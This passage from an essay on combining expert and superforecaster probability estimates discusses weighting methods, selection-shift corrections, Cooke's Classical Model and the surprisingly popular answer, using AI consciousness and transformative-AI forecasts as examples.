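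The choice of τ² matters far more. Someone who thinks forecasters know too little about consciousness could raise the forecasters' τ² to 2, which would give the specialists 79% of the weight and a pooled estimate of 41%. Someone who distrusts the specialists to the same degree would get a pooled estimate of 22%. No survey has measured τ² for either group, so a reader's general opinion of the two groups can influence the choice of τ², and therefore the result, without anyone noticing.

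The assumption that the groups' shifts are unconnected is also doubtful, given how Caviola and Saad recruited them. If half of the variance in each group's shift came from a common source, the standard deviation of the pooled estimate would rise from 0.60 to 0.69.

### Transformative AI

Specialists' and outsiders' latest forecasts of transformative AI are similar. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies. Level 9, a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, is roughly the standard for transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10, and superforecasters gave 31.5%.

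The experts' and superforecasters' medians on AGI in the same survey are similarly close. Both groups give an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by their median year. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 for the experts and by 2047 for the superforecasters.

METR (2025) found a wider gap on a question about the route to transformative AI. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up threefold by 2029, as might happen if AI took over much of AI research. The experts gave a probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%, a gap of 1.06 in log-odds.

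Track records can help set the weights. On the tournament's four resolved AI questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score was about 1.4 times the experts'. One rough way to use this is to keep τ² at 0.5 for the experts and raise it to 0.7 for the superforecasters. With v at 2.25 and LEAP's full panel of 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, the experts get 59% of the weight on the question about 2040. In METR's much smaller sample, they get 54%.

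The four questions also suggest a different correction, which is to adjust both groups' answers for underestimating AI progress. On average, experts assigned a probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters assigned 9.7%. The table is based on two separate assumptions, that the experts have a selection shift of +0.5 and that a habit of underestimating AI lowered both groups' answers by 0.5.

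| Estimate | Level 9 or 10 by 2040 | Threefold speed-up by 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 35% | 20% |
| Superforecasters alone | 31.5% | 8% |
| Pooled, no correction | 34% | 13% |
| Pooled, experts corrected for selection | 27% | 11% |
| Pooled, both corrected for underestimating AI | 45% | 20% |
| Pooled, both corrections | 38% | 16% |

The weights hardly affect these results. The superforecasters and experts performed equally well on LEAP's questions, which would justify giving them the same τ², but doing so lowers both pooled estimates by less than one percentage point. The correction for underestimating AI has the largest effect. It changes the estimates more than a selection shift of the same size because it applies to both groups.

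The right size for that correction is hard to judge. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds is small compared with the misses in the tournament, since raising 24.6% to even odds would take 1.12. But the forecasters have seen four more years of progress and have probably corrected some of the error themselves. However, the LEAP survey closed in May 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so its answers may already be out of date.

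### Weighting people by their answers to test questions

Performance weighting goes further and gives each person a weight based on how well they answer questions with known answers. The best-known version is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how it works:

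1. The organisers write test questions from the experts' own field. The organisers know the answers, and the experts do not.
2. For each question, every expert gives a value they think the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 95% chance of falling below.
3. A score for statistical accuracy measures how well the true answers fit these ranges. About 5% should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest.
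4. A score for informativeness rewards narrow ranges.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight, and the organisers set the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best.
6. The organisers average the experts' probability distributions, using these weights.

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the person being scored. It penalizes poor calibration severely. With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four ranges. Someone who gets 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62, while someone who gets 5 in each range, so that half of the answers fall outside their 90% ranges, scores 0.00014. If the two were equally informative, the better-calibrated person would get more than 4,000 times the weight.

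Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested performance weighting on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They set the weights using 80% of the questions in each study and scored the forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they produced narrower ranges, although the equally weighted forecasts had slightly better accuracy scores on the held-out questions.

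They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such cases, so some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

However, much of the gain did not require weighting the experts by performance. Averaging their best guesses typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as averaging their whole distributions equally. A survey that asks for ranges as well as best guesses could therefore get much of the benefit without test questions.

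Critics have questioned both the tests of Cooke's method and the weights it gives experts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that an earlier validation scored the method using the same questions and formula that set its weights. The later tests used separate questions but the same kind of score. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used a different score and found that a method based on Bayes' theorem did better than Cooke's on most questions in an older set of studies. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgements, while many studies use about ten questions.

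Test questions that share a cause also carry less information than the same number of independent questions. In three studies that Calleo examined, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, no number of questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones. This limit arises in the same way as τ² does among specialists who share a bias.

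This is a serious problem for AI because scores on mathematics, coding and exam questions all depend on how fast models improve in general. A year of rapid progress would give most of the weight to people who always expect rapid progress. Better test sets would include questions about regulation, costs and adoption, where optimists can be wrong.

Performance weighting cannot be used for forecasts about digital minds, because nobody knows the answer to any question about which machines are conscious. Scoring forecasters on questions about AI progress or brain experiments instead would measure a different skill.

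### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, offer a method that needs no known answers. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in the state. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to say yes. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore very high. The actual share is lower, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

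Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these two figures but not which case is real, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, fewer people have said yes than predicted. A majority vote would choose "yes" in either case.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge questions, where most predictions were close to an even split and so gave the method little information. On the 290 items where people also rated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence.

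The method looks well suited to AI consciousness because it works for claims that nobody can check, but it succeeds only if the people with better information can also predict how others will answer. The Harrisburg voters can predict the common mistake because they know a specific fact that most people don't. Specialists on digital minds mostly rely on published arguments, and may misjudge how many of their colleagues accept them.

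Self-selection can also make a belief surprisingly popular. Suppose 40% of a field accepts a claim and everyone knows this. If believers are keener to answer, 55% of respondents might accept it. The claim would then be more popular than people predicted, even though the believers knew nothing the others didn't.

This may have happened in Caviola and Saad's survey, where the digital minds researchers and the AI experts guessed too low when asked for their own group's median. If we loosely treat this as a test of surprising popularity, both results support an estimate higher than the medians alone suggest. The survey's forecasters guessed too high, which supports a lower estimate. AI researchers in the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues also guessed too high when asked about their peers' answers for 2034, though self-selection is less likely to explain that result.

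### The case against discounting specialists

Defenders of specialists can object to subtracting a selection shift at all, arguing that specialists have the evidence and that outsiders should defer to people who know more. On the tournament's four AI questions, giving the experts and superforecasters equal weight in log-odds would have produced an average Brier score of 0.72, worse than the 0.58 for the experts alone.

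But the same treatment would have helped with forecasts of climate technology, where the experts were more optimistic and progress was slow. Specialists' extra knowledge also matters less when the evidence is public, as most of the arguments about machine consciousness are.

A second objection is that every group's motives can be doubted. A sceptic can say that digital minds researchers want their subject to matter. The researchers can reply that AI companies would prefer their products to have no feelings, and that superforecasters built their reputations by predicting that little would change. If we ignored every group whose motives could be doubted, we would have no estimates left.

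This is a good argument against discounting only one side, and against inferring from a motive how far someone's estimate has shifted, or that it has shifted at all. But evidence of the size and direction of one group's shift is a reason to correct for it, even if other groups have shifted too, and to look for their shifts as well. When there is only a suspicion, a larger τ² for that group is more appropriate than a subtraction, because it reduces the group's weight without assuming which way its members lean.

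### The case for equal weights

Others would simply give the groups equal weight. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes Winkler and Poses's finding that simple averages seem to do as well as or better than "fancier combining methods". Estimated weights contain errors, and an analyst can choose them to get a preferred answer.

Differences in skill may also be too small to justify unequal weights. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert and concludes that each has different weaknesses and none is especially reliable. In the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

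In the digital minds example, equal weights do almost as well as inverse-variance weights. They give 30% instead of 32%, and the error variance is only 2% higher. This will generally be true when two groups have similar error variances.

The equal weights have to go to groups, however, not individuals. Counting all 25 people equally would give the 18 digital minds researchers 72% of the weight and raise the estimate to 38%, only because Caviola and Saad recruited more of them. Equal weighting also assumes that no group is much worse informed than another, which would be hard to defend if the outsiders had never thought about the question. It also doesn't correct for any shift caused by self-selection, so someone who prefers equal weights still has to decide whether to correct the answers first.

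### Reporting a range to a decision-maker

Readers can't see most of these choices in a single pooled number. A report on digital minds by 2040 would be more useful if it gave the two groups' raw answers (50.5% and 15%), the uncorrected pool of 32%, and the range of 16% to 37% that results from different assumptions about selection. It could add that, with the remaining error included, 80% ranges around those estimates would run from about 8% at the lowest to 56% at the highest. Even these ranges assume that the two groups' shifts are unrelated.

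The decision-maker needs to know whether the choice of assumption would change the decision. Suppose a company could spend $1 million on protections that would prevent harm it values at $10 million if digital minds exist by 2040. The spending is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. Every estimate in the table of shifts is above 10%, so the company can go ahead without settling how self-selected the specialists are. If the protections would prevent only $4 million of harm, the threshold is 25%, and the decision depends on which shift the company assumes. Paying for research on the shift might then be worthwhile.

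If the decision requires one number, the company can average the probabilities across the scenarios, since at most one set of assumptions is right. With equal chances for specialist shifts of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and no shift for the forecasters, the average is 26%. The equal chances are also an assumption to state.

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use AGI forecasts to prepare for several scenarios instead of planning around a best estimate. They also recommend naming in advance the events that would prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks without human help. For digital minds, a suitable event would be a survey of newcomers to the field whose results place the selection shift near either end of the assumed range.
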